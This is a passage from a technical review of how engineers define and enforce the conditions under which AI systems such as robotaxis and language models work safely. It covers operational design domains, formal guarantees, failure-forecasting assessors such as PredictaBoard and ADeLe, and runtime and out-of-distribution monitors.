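A more basic limitation is that the method shows where data exist, not where the system works. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous conditions remain in the ODD if they appear in the records of acceptable operation. If a fleet of cars drives past the same badly marked junction every day, the method will place that junction well inside the domain. The aviation test has the same limitation because it measured agreement with a domain people had already defined, without checking whether the instructions to pilots were right. To find the safety envelope, engineers also need to know how each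 recorded case turned out.

Wiesbrock's model adds the frequency of each condition, which a list of permitted values leaves out. The engineer first draws up a structured list of the things the system may encounter and their attributes, then states how common each value is. For a railway, the engineer might state that 10% of lines are urban and 40% carry freight. There are too many combinations to write down a probability for each, so the engineer describes only the main connections, for example that it snows only when it is cold, or that high-speed lines have gentler curves. An algorithm then looks for probabilities that match the stated frequencies and fit the connections as closely as possible.

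The result is a program that generates random test cases in realistic proportions. Wiesbrock demonstrates it on a railway with signals, stations, woods, weather and two roads that cross the track. Where statistics were missing, Wiesbrock often treats all values as equally likely, and the demonstration leaves out some connections between variables, such as drivers slowing down before a crossing. A research project has used a rudimentary version of the program to produce scenes for testing an object detector. Wiesbrock leaves for later a detailed trial on a real AI system and a comparison with conventional methods.

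Testing a system on cases in realistic proportions is a good way to estimate how often it will fail, but not to discover rare dangers. If a hazardous combination occurs once in a million cases, a representative sample of 30,000 will probably not include it. Engineers who use this model would still need other tests designed to find such combinations.

### Proof within a model of the world

A proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions, including cases that nobody has tested. No number of test drives could do that. For example, at its rainy-night limit of 50 km/h, the imaginary robotaxi can stop within about 31 m if it reacts within half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² or more. If it also detects every pedestrian at least 35 m away, it can always stop in time for a pedestrian who stays in place.

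Guaranteed Safe AI, which Zhou and colleagues contrast with assessors, seeks guarantees of this kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) gives it three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of what counts as safe; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. Depending on the problem, the proof may rule out harm entirely or put a limit on its probability.

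The guarantee holds only where the world model is accurate. If worn tyres reduce the robotaxi's braking to 3 m/s², it needs 39 m to stop and may hit a pedestrian it detects at 35 m. The algebra is still correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the car now has. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) similarly points out that a verified program can act unsafely if a robot misjudges its surroundings or if an action has a different effect from the one in the model.

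A simple inequality shows how much this matters:

chance of harm ≤ chance that the model is wrong + chance of harm if the model is right

Suppose a proof limits the second term to one in a billion trips, but the model is wrong on one trip in 10,000. The guarantee for actual trips is then only about one in 10,000, though the true risk may be lower because a wrong model doesn't always lead to a crash. To show that the model is wrong no more often than that, engineers would need about 30,000 representative trips on which its assumptions held. The rule of three therefore still applies, but to failures of the assumptions instead of to crashes. That can be a great improvement, because engineers can measure braking on every trip.

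Someone also has to write the specification. Speed limits and boundaries on a map are fairly easy to express mathematically, but a rule like "don't frighten the passengers" is not. Some researchers use language models to translate written instructions into formal logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that these translations usually follow the rules of the formal language but often get the instruction's meaning wrong. A proof based on a bad translation can make people confident that a system follows the original instruction even if it doesn't.

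World models are also hard to build. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research priority but notes that models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". To illustrate what can and can't become verified code, it describes a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but could not write down the exact process by which they recognise their mother's face. Similarly, engineers can prove things about a car's braking much more easily than about how it recognises pedestrians.

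One response is for the AI system to learn its world model from experience. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions aren't enough to make such a model safe, because errors in observation, memory or control can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that engineers can still analyse formally, with a measured error for whatever the model simplifies. Engineers could include that error in the guarantee. But the measurement would be reliable only in conditions like those in which they made it, so they would still need to know whether the next trip resembled the earlier ones.

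*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, even with a perfect specification, no fixed verifier can certify every safe case once cases can be arbitrarily complex. An operator who runs the system only when there is a proof would therefore lose some safe cases. This limit wouldn't cause the operator to accept dangerous ones, because a sound verifier never certifies a case that is unsafe within its model.

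### Conditions as a neural network receives them

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that engineers who rely too heavily on written operating domains describe the wrong thing. People describe conditions with words such as "fog" and "rain", but a neural network receives arrays of numbers. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, for example, is about 1.2 million numbers, and the network's output depends on patterns among them that may not match any human category. Fog may be less of a problem for the network than for a driver, while something in a sunny street may make the network's output completely wrong.

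In one example, YOLO v5, a program that detects objects in images, classified a photograph of street art on a building as a bus. An operational design domain (ODD) would probably describe the scene as a dry city street in daylight, which is among the easiest conditions for driving. Dividing the ODD more finely by weather, light and road type wouldn't help unless someone had thought to include street art.

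The University of York researchers contrast this with ordinary machinery. If a pump works between 5 and 40 °C, its operator can use a thermometer to tell when the temperature leaves that range. With a neural network, they argue, making the ODD more detailed or adding training data will "at best" fill a few more holes. Doing so may even be harmful, because engineers may take a long list of tested conditions as proof that they have covered everything.

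The objection also applies to Wiesbrock's method, in which engineers keep dividing conditions until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within each class. If the network responds to patterns that people don't notice, engineers won't know where to divide next. The objection is weaker for a system like the collision-avoidance software that Christensen and colleagues studied, because engineers describe its domain with the same few quantities that the software receives, such as the difference in altitude and the time until closest approach.

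Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers "interrogate" a trained network to find out where it actually works. Engineers would still begin with a written domain and use it to design and train the network. They would then probe the network for gaps, building on existing methods that test how well it copes with disturbances and unfamiliar inputs. For each gap, they would first look for a remedy elsewhere in the system, such as a laser sensor that could show that the bus on the wall is flat. They would retrain the network only if the danger was serious and nothing else could deal with it. The results would also help them build monitors that detect when the system has left its real domain.

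The paper reports no experiment, and its authors are "unsure how feasible" the approach would be. Engineers would have to translate what they find inside the network into terms they can use in a safety analysis, and some patterns may have no useful translation. Retraining the network to close one gap could open others, and engineers would then have to repeat much of the work. It is also unclear how to judge a network that leaves its real domain for a fraction of a second and then returns.

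Even with a perfect map of the network's domain, people would still need a written description of the operating conditions. Regulators have to specify where a car may drive, and passengers have to decide whether to book a trip. The school district in Austin could ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road at certain hours because both sides understood the request. They could not have negotiated over a boundary defined by a million pixel values. Wiesbrock similarly argues that a readable description lets a customer, a tester and an auditor agree on what a promise of 90% accuracy refers to. Christensen and colleagues also intend their method to support experts, not replace them.

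This is a good reason to keep the written domain, but it doesn't address Ryan and McDermid's complaint that the network may fail inside it. Statistical testing partly addresses it. If murals are as common on the test streets as on the streets where the car will drive, the measured failure rate will include the mistakes they cause, even if nobody has a category for murals. But engineers can't use that rate to keep the car away from murals, because the ODD doesn't distinguish streets with murals from streets without them.

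## Can anyone foresee which tasks a language model will get wrong?

Engineers can start setting limits for a car by listing roads, speeds and weather. But a language model accepts almost any text, and a list of permitted topics is a poor guide to its mistakes. An operator who wants to reject inputs the model will get wrong therefore needs a prediction for each one. That prediction could come from the user, the model itself, or an assessor trained on the model's past results.

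### What people expect of a model

In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, Carlini (2023) invited the public to predict how GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would do on 28 questions. For each question, players enter the probability that GPT-4 answers correctly. The game scores them by log-loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. A player who says 90% scores 0.11 if GPT-4 gets the question right and 2.30 if it doesn't. A player who says 50% every time scores 0.69.

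In Carlini's published results, the average player's loss was higher than 0.69, the loss from always answering 50%, on 26 of the 28 questions. The exceptions were the capital of France and a calculus exercise. Across all the questions, the average loss was about 1.40, twice the loss from always answering 50%.

The players could still predict GPT-4's performance to some extent. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) interprets the game as showing that people only marginally beat random guessing. Log-loss heavily penalizes overconfidence, so a minority of players who were almost certain and wrong could account for much of the bad average. Carlini also looked for questions that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses, and GPT-4's performance on these is presumably harder to predict than on everyday requests. The game covers GPT-4 as it was at launch, and Carlini warns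 that later models probably behave very differently.

In ordinary use, people learn what a model can do by trying it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied what people infer from one answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 kinds of task.

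Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't lead anyone to revise their estimates, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that seemed likely to. They also trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicts that people do so 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then used these predicted beliefs to score eight language models on how well people's expectations matched the models' actual answers. GPT-4 scored best on the assumption that people use a model whenever they think it more likely to be right than wrong, but worst on the assumption that they insist on 99% confidence. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

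But the scores at 99% are very close, ranging from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. They depend almost entirely on the questions each model gets wrong, and they imply that people would put the chance of a correct answer to those questions at a little over 60%, whichever of the eight models they were using. So the experiment is better evidence that people couldn't recognise any model's failures than that they did worse with the most capable one.

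In one of the paper's examples, Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly worked out how much of an increase in income people would spend. Participants who saw this became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. That inference would usually be right about a human economist, but Llama-2 got the arithmetic question wrong.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could at least rely on models for easy tasks. It covered 32 models from the GPT (OpenAI), LLaMA (Meta) and BLOOM (an open project) families. The tasks were additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and changes to a given text, such as putting a list of drugs in alphabetical order. The researchers estimated difficulty from measurable features, such as the number of carries in a sum, and used a survey to convert these into the share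 of people expected to fail.

Models did worse on tasks that people find harder, so a person's sense of difficulty helps somewhat to predict errors. But it didn't identify a range of difficulty in which the models were safe to rely on. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard tasks, though it was nearly perfect on science questions of up to medium difficulty. Wording also affected results, and the paper gives the example of a model that fails when told to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds when the user types the sum in figures.

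Newer models in the study also declined to answer far less often. Older ones frequently produced something that wasn't an answer, which users could easily recognise as a failure, while newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. In a second survey, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues asked people to judge the models' outputs, and many accepted wrong answers as right. People judged reliably mainly on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check.

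The study left out models that use tools or reason at length, so the particular mistakes are probably out of date. More recent work suggests that people still have trouble judging an answer once they have it. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which a model's explanations didn't help people judge reliably whether a statement was correct, even when the model's internal probabilities were well calibrated. The model therefore contained useful information that didn't reach the user.

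Specialists may be able to predict errors better in their own field. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026), the models answered nearly all the multiple-choice questions correctly. Their errors were concentrated in questions that required updating a probability on new evidence, or on topics where scientific knowledge is still changing. A genetic counsellor could use this pattern to decide which answers to check. But the researchers found it after marking the answers, which is easier than predicting errors on new questions. The models also made identical mistakes on the hardest questions, so asking a second model might not have exposed them.

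### What a model expects of itself

One can also ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for this probability before each of 1,140 programming tasks and found that every model overestimated its success rate.

Most of them could still rank the tasks better than chance. The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every success above every failure has an AUROC of 1.

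In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, AUROC rose with capability only in Anthropic's Claude family. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models. Reasoning models are hard to test this way because they may solve the whole task in hidden reasoning before they state a probability.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton asked agents, after they had finished a task, how confident they were in the result. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline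 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. The agents attempted every task five times.

On both benchmarks, recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer overall to their actual success rate. Claude models were particularly good. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it completed from those it failed, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than older ones.

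The τ-bench result warrants some caution because it comes from only 130 attempts, five at each of 26 tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time fails 26 of those attempts, and the failures may come from just a few tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one set of software tools around the models for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that a different set could change the results.

Faulty answer keys can make an agent look overconfident. If an agent completes a task correctly and is confident that it did, but the answer key is wrong, the researchers count a confident failure. When they removed the 24 faulty tasks, measured calibration improved for almost every agent. Testers need to check their answer keys before concluding that a model judges its own work poorly.

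A model's measured confidence also depends on how an operator asks for it. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite research in which different methods of extracting confidence agreed poorly with one another and only partly indicated whether answers were correct.

### Why calibration alone can't support a rejection rule

An agent that succeeds at 800 of 1,000 tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is like the assessor that gave every car trip the same score. The agent is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can only accept all the tasks, including the 200 failures, or reject them all.

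Now suppose a second agent also succeeds at 800 of 1,000 tasks but reports 95% confidence on 700 of them and 45% on the other 300. If both figures are accurate, it succeeds at 665 of the first group and 135 of the second. An operator who accepts only the 700 has 35 failures instead of 200. The two agents have the same success rate and are equally well calibrated, but only the second one's confidence helps the operator decide which tasks to reject.

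Poor calibration is much easier to repair. If the second agent had reported 99% and 90%, the operator could compare these figures with past results and treat them as 95% and 45%. The first agent gives every task the same score, so correcting its scores would not help the operator sort the tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues base their overall predictability score for agents on the Brier score alone. That score can look good because failures are rare, even if an agent's confidence doesn't separate its successes from its failures. An operator who plans to reject cases should therefore check discrimination separately, which the paper's breakdown allows.

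An agent's failures are hard to forecast partly because its behaviour is inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents that could complete a task often failed it on another attempt, even when the researchers had turned off the usual source of randomness in a model's output. They measure consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in three attempts out of five scores 0.04. If that agent's long-run success rate is also three in five, the best possible forecast for its next attempt is a 60% chance of success, which will be off by 40 percentage points if the agent succeeds and 60 if it fails.

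Rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning also affected some models' success rates considerably. Technical faults, such as a tool returning an error, disrupted most models less than a new wording did. An assessor would therefore need to know both what the user wanted and how they phrased the request.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models used to automate medical assessments. Researchers ran 12 models three times each. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run. Anyone who had tested those models only once, on a good run, would have ranked them among the best. Similarly, if developers record only one attempt per case when training an assessor, it learns partly from chance results.

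### Training a separate assessor

An assessor can be much smaller than the model it assesses. In *Reject Before You Run* (2022), Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used small language models to predict when GPT-3 would fail at data wrangling, which means putting messy data such as dates and names into a standard form. They rejected a case if the assessor predicted less than a 1% chance of success. As mentioned earlier, this avoided 46% of failures and lost 1.5% of correct answers. It also saved computing time, because GPT-3 didn't have to run on the rejected cases.

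The rule rejected far more failures than successes, but the remaining cases weren't necessarily safe. If GPT-3 had failed on 500 of 1,000 cases, for example, the rule would have rejected 230 failures and about 8 successes. Of the 762 cases left, 270 (35%) would still have been failures. A threshold of 1% removes only the nearly hopeless cases, so an operator who needs a low error rate has to reject many doubtful ones too.

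Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard to measure how many cases remain after that. It tests each language model together with an assessor, which is not allowed to see the model's answer. For each pair, it ranks the cases by how likely the assessor rates the model to succeed, then draws an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows the model's accuracy on the remaining cases as the operator rejects more of the lowest-ranked ones. Here is an invented example in which a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly.

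| Questions accepted | Correct answers among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 75 | 75% |
| The 80 most promising | 68 | 85% |
| The 60 most promising | 55 | 92% |
| The 30 most promising | 29 | 97% |

The predictably valid region is the largest share of cases that the operator can accept while keeping the error rate within a chosen tolerance. In this example, the region covers 80% of cases at a tolerance of 20%, 60% at 10%, 30% at 5%, and none at 1%. A model that always failed would have no such region at any of these tolerances, so a model can't score well on this measure by failing predictably.

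The PredictaBoard experiments used 41 language models and 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The researchers converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question's words or meaning. They combined four kinds of embedding with three standard statistical methods to make 12 assessors for each model, which gave 492 pairs of a model and an assessor.

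Most of the assessors ranked questions little better or worse than chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. Some pairs had a large predictably valid region at a tolerance of 20%, which isn't surprising since the best model was right 75% of the time. The region was far smaller at 10% and close to zero for every pair below 5%. It was generally smaller still on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult tasks the assessors hadn't trained on.

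The best pair of model and assessor at one error tolerance was not always the best at another. An operator should therefore choose the two together, for the error rate the job allows, instead of picking the most accurate model and adding an assessor later.

The researchers meant these results as simple baselines for others to beat, not as a limit on what assessors can do. Their assessors used only the text of the question. A better assessor might also use the activity inside the model as it processes the question, which PredictaBoard allows. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite Schellaert and colleagues (2024), whose assessors predicted success on more than 100 kinds of task better than the models' own confidence did.

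### Forecasts based on what a task demands

An embedding may capture that a question is about chemistry but not what makes it hard. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", replaces the embedding with a description of the abilities a task requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on PredictaBoard, introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The paper appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

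The method begins with 18 scales for rating tasks. Eleven cover the general abilities a task requires, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five cover the knowledge it requires, for example of natural science or everyday life. The last two cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, meaning the task doesn't require the ability at all, to 5 or above. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 roughly match the stages of education from primary school to postgraduate study.

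A puzzle about one character's false belief, for instance, might demand level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning. A guide to each scale describes the levels, with three examples of each. A nineteenth number measures how hard the question is to answer correctly by guessing, because a multiple-choice question is easier than the same question without options.

The researchers collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rate each question on all 18 scales. That produced 289,944 ratings, far more than people could reasonably have done by hand. To check them, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 and discussed their larger disagreements until they settled them. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on a scale where 0.7 usually counts as good. Independent raters would have been a stronger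 check, since these five had helped develop the method.

They then gave the questions to 15 language models and recorded which answers were correct. For each model and each scale, they plotted the success rate at every level, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. A smooth curve fitted to these points shows how quickly the model's success falls as the demand rises. The model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, and its 18 abilities make up its ability profile.

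Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, which means that it is as likely to fail as to succeed on tasks at that level. An operator who needs 95% success would have to find the lower level at which the curve reaches 95%.

Comparing a model's ability profile with a task's demands can explain why the model is likely to fail. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. The profiles also showed that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, and that models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, mathematics and questions about other people's beliefs.

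Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained an assessor for each model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, using only the 19 numbers for that question. Each assessor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. For comparison, they also trained a random forest on word embeddings and fine-tuned a small Llama model to make the prediction from the full text. The table gives each assessor's AUROC, with the average gap between predicted and actual success rates in brackets.

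| Test questions | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (1 point) | 0.81 (3 points) | 0.84 (4 points) |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 (2 points) | 0.74 (5 points) | 0.79 (8 points) |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 (4 points) | 0.48 (11 points) | 0.69 (12 points) |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels ranked questions about as well as the fine-tuned model did, and with better calibration. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training with the demand levels took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model.

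The advantage of demand levels grew on benchmarks left out of training, where the assessor based on word embeddings ranked questions slightly worse than chance. That assessor had apparently learned to associate certain words with success or failure, and those associations did not hold on the new benchmarks. Demand levels held up better because a question that requires difficult logic is likely to be hard whatever its subject.

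Even so, the demand-based assessor was much worse at distinguishing successes from failures on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, the most capable model in the study. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on the new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers think the training questions covered too few combinations of demands and included too few that were hard enough for the best models to get wrong. They expect a broader collection of questions to close most of the gap, but they haven't yet shown this.

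Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that the method is about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, including on unfamiliar tasks. The preprint reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks, so the summary seems to have confused two measures. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the assessor's forecasts are correct. On new benchmarks, the AUROCs are 0.83 and 0.82.

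### Newer models and agents

The most capable model in ADeLe's published tables is o1, which OpenAI has since replaced. Microsoft mentions that GPT-5, a later reasoning model, also does better than standard models on logic and mathematics, but gives no figures for how well an assessor predicts its failures. The current scales may be a poor fit for newer systems, because the best of the 15 models still succeeded fairly often even at level 5, and a test can't show the limits of a model that seldom fails it.

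Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose adding a second set of levels above 5 and including harder questions. Old results would remain comparable because the scales measure what a question demands, not how a model ranks against others. But each new model would still need its own test results before anyone could train an assessor for it, and an operator who switches models can't assume the old assessor still applies.

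ADeLe was also built for text questions with a single answer that software can check. The researchers left out tasks with long outputs or several valid answers, and the collection includes few tasks that require adapting to events, as agents must. For example, a customer may change a request halfway through, or a website may have moved the button the agent needs, and no assessor could infer either fact from the original instruction.

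Small forecasting errors also compound over a long task. If an agent needs 20 steps, each step succeeds independently, and one failure ruins the result, then the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and about 67% of the time when each is 98% reliable. An assessor that is off by one percentage point on each step would therefore be off by about 15 points on the task. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which makes this calculation too pessimistic for some tasks, but the assessor then also has to predict whether they will.

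The evidence is less encouraging for agents than for question answering. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that people couldn't reliably anticipate the failures of an agent that writes software. In the Princeton experiments, calibration and discrimination were modestly worse on GAIA's harder tasks, although individual models varied a great deal. The researchers also asked for confidence only at the end of each task, which may be too late to prevent a mistake such as an airline agent refunding the wrong customer.

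### How good would a forecast have to be?

Whether an assessor is good enough depends on its AUROC and on how many errors the operator can tolerate. The table below estimates the share of cases an operator could accept if a model is right 75% of the time. It assumes the assessor's scores for successes and failures follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Real scores will differ, but the table's pattern is similar to what PredictaBoard found.

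| AUROC | Similar to | Accepted at 10% errors | Accepted at 5% errors | Accepted at 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | The best assessors in PredictaBoard | 24% | 3% | Almost none |
| 0.75 | ADeLe on new benchmarks | 41% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 0.84 | ADeLe on familiar tasks | 65% | 39% | 6% |

An assessor like ADeLe's could already be useful where errors are only a nuisance. A company that tolerates a 10% error rate could let the model answer about two-thirds of familiar questions and pass the rest to staff. If it tolerated only 1%, staff would have to answer 94% of familiar questions and nearly all unfamiliar ones. For the model to handle half of all cases with a 1% error rate, the assessor would need an AUROC of about 0.96. To handle the same share with one error in 1,000, it would need about 0.99.

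A more accurate model would help even if the assessor didn't improve. If the model were right 95% of the time and the assessor's AUROC stayed at 0.84, the operator could accept about 55% of cases at the 1% limit, instead of 6%. For many uses, improving the model may be an easier way to enlarge the safe region than improving the forecasts. But a model that rarely fails provides few examples of failure for training the assessor, so the assessor's AUROC might not stay at 0.84.

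Low error rates are also hard to confirm. By the rule of three, confirming a limit of one error in 1,000 requires 3,000 accepted cases without an error. If a model is right 75% of the time, an assessor with an AUROC of 0.84 would accept fewer than ten of ADeLe's 16,108 questions at that limit. The answer keys would also have to be nearly perfect, because if one key in 100 is wrong, nobody can use the test to show that a model errs only once in 1,000 questions.

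ADeLe's assessor had an average calibration error of only about one percentage point on familiar tasks, which is excellent for estimating how a model will do on a whole batch of questions. But an operator who needs 99.9% success can't tolerate a one-point error in forecasts near the top of the scale, because 98.9% success means 11 times as many failures.

Most of this research predicts whether an answer is correct, while high-stakes users mainly need to know whether it will cause harm. A wrong answer may do no damage, and an agent can complete its task while exposing a customer's private data. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of ADeLe's co-authors, suggests extending the scales to cover what models tend to do as well as what they can do.

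An assessor would need examples of harm to learn to make such forecasts. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and that serious violations were rare in the newest models. An assessor would therefore have very few serious cases to learn from.

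## How is a system kept inside its safe conditions while it runs?

A forecast made before a trip can become wrong within ten minutes of setting off, so a component called a runtime monitor checks during operation whether the system is still inside its permitted conditions. The imaginary robotaxi may not drive in more than 7.6 mm of rain per hour. Several times a second, it measures the rain and compares the reading with this limit. If the rain exceeds the limit, the robotaxi begins its fallback, such as handing over to a person or stopping.

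The car starts its fallback at 6 mm, to leave a margin. If the rain hovers around 6 mm, the car could start and cancel the fallback over and over, which engineers call chattering. One remedy is to let the car resume only after the rain has stayed below 5 mm for ten minutes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls a monitor "latched" if it keeps the fallback going until a separate release condition is met.

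### Checking what instruments can measure

Direct checks of speed, location or temperature are the easiest to trust, because the monitor only has to compare a number with a limit. The limit needs a margin. For example, if a drone's measured position may be off by 5 m and it needs 40 m to turn round, the monitor has to act at least 45 m from the edge of the drone's permitted airspace. The monitor also has to check its own instruments, since a rain sensor stuck at zero will report dry weather in a storm. Hobbs and colleagues recommend watching for missing signals and for readings outside a reasonable range.

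A program can also measure whether a camera image is sharp, bright and unobstructed. A good result shows that the image is usable, but not that the neural network will interpret it correctly. For example, an image of the street art that a network mistook for a bus could pass any test of image quality.

Other conditions have no instrument to measure them. The robotaxi's ODD excludes street festivals and unmapped road works, so something has to recognise them. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could do this without special training. They collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 things an ODD might mention, including signs, road markings, scenery and weather, and measured how often a model named the one each image was meant to show.

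OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 40% when given all 232 names in one list. It scored 73% with the best method, which divided the list among five specialised prompts, such as one for weather and one for signs, and told the model how to reason about each. It scored only 22% when asked to identify the type of road first, because mistakes at that stage carried over into the next. With the best method, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 73%, while two open models scored 67% and 45%.

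A car with such a monitor would miss about a quarter of the conditions it was supposed to avoid, and the test was in some ways easier than driving. The researchers had picked images that showed each item clearly, mostly in daylight. They tested recognition of single items but not the overall judgment of whether a car was inside its ODD. In a moving car, the monitor could check each item several times, but it might make the same mistake every time.

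The researchers also used a public collection of street images with fewer, more common items, which let them count false detections. GPT-4o found 92% of the items, and 18% of its detections were wrong. Gemini found 98%, but 29% of its detections were wrong. Ünal and colleagues conclude that the models aren't good enough to serve as a car's only ODD sensor, though they could help people check a route in advance. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

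### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that checks for a list of conditions will miss any that aren't on the list. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to fill this gap. They score how different each input seems from the training data and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

Many detectors take the score from the network they are monitoring. One method uses the network's confidence. A network trained on cats, aeroplanes and trucks might give a clear photograph of a cat probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and an odd image 40%, 35% and 25%. A detector that requires at least 70% for the top class would flag the second image. Another method uses the features, which are the numbers the network computes from an image just before it chooses a class. For a single feature, the score is

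distance = |feature − class average| / standard deviation within the class

The detector flags an image that is far from every class. When there are many features, it uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for features that tend to vary together.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score measures what the operator wants to know. Low confidence means the network can't separate the classes it was trained on, which also happens with ambiguous images of familiar things. A large distance means the features are unusual, but an unfamiliar object can have ordinary features. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training hadn't required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the detector treated most dogs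 as normal cats. Larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar images didn't remove the problem.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) draws on the related "familiarity hypothesis" that detectors relying only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies that consist of something new. For example, if a cable hangs across an ordinary street at windscreen height, the road, cars and houses all look normal, and the network may have no feature that responds to the cable.

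Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, credits deep learning and large vision models with major improvements in detection but warns that "No method can guarantee to detect all novelty". This may seem to contradict an earlier result by Dietterich's own team, which Creighton (2018), in *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, describes as a guarantee of finding 99% of new objects. But that guarantee needs a sample that represents what the system will encounter, and an estimate of the share of new objects in it that is not too low. The sample doesn't need labels, because the share of new objects above a threshold follows by subtraction. If 5% of the sample is new, then

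share of new objects flagged = (share of sample flagged − 0.95 × share of known objects flagged) / 0.05

Suppose 5% of the objects in a sample are new, and a threshold flags 14.45% of the sample and 10% of known objects. It then flags 99% of the new ones. The guarantee covers only the mix of new objects in the sample, so it doesn't extend to a type of vehicle that first appears on the roads next year. It also doesn't limit false alarms, and in this example about two-thirds of the alarms are for known objects.

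An alarm may also give little idea of how to respond. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that several detectors separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones well, but gave overlapping scores to very different kinds of unfamiliar image. A car's detector might therefore give the same score to mud on the camera, which needs to be cleaned off, and to a strange object in the road, which the car needs to avoid.

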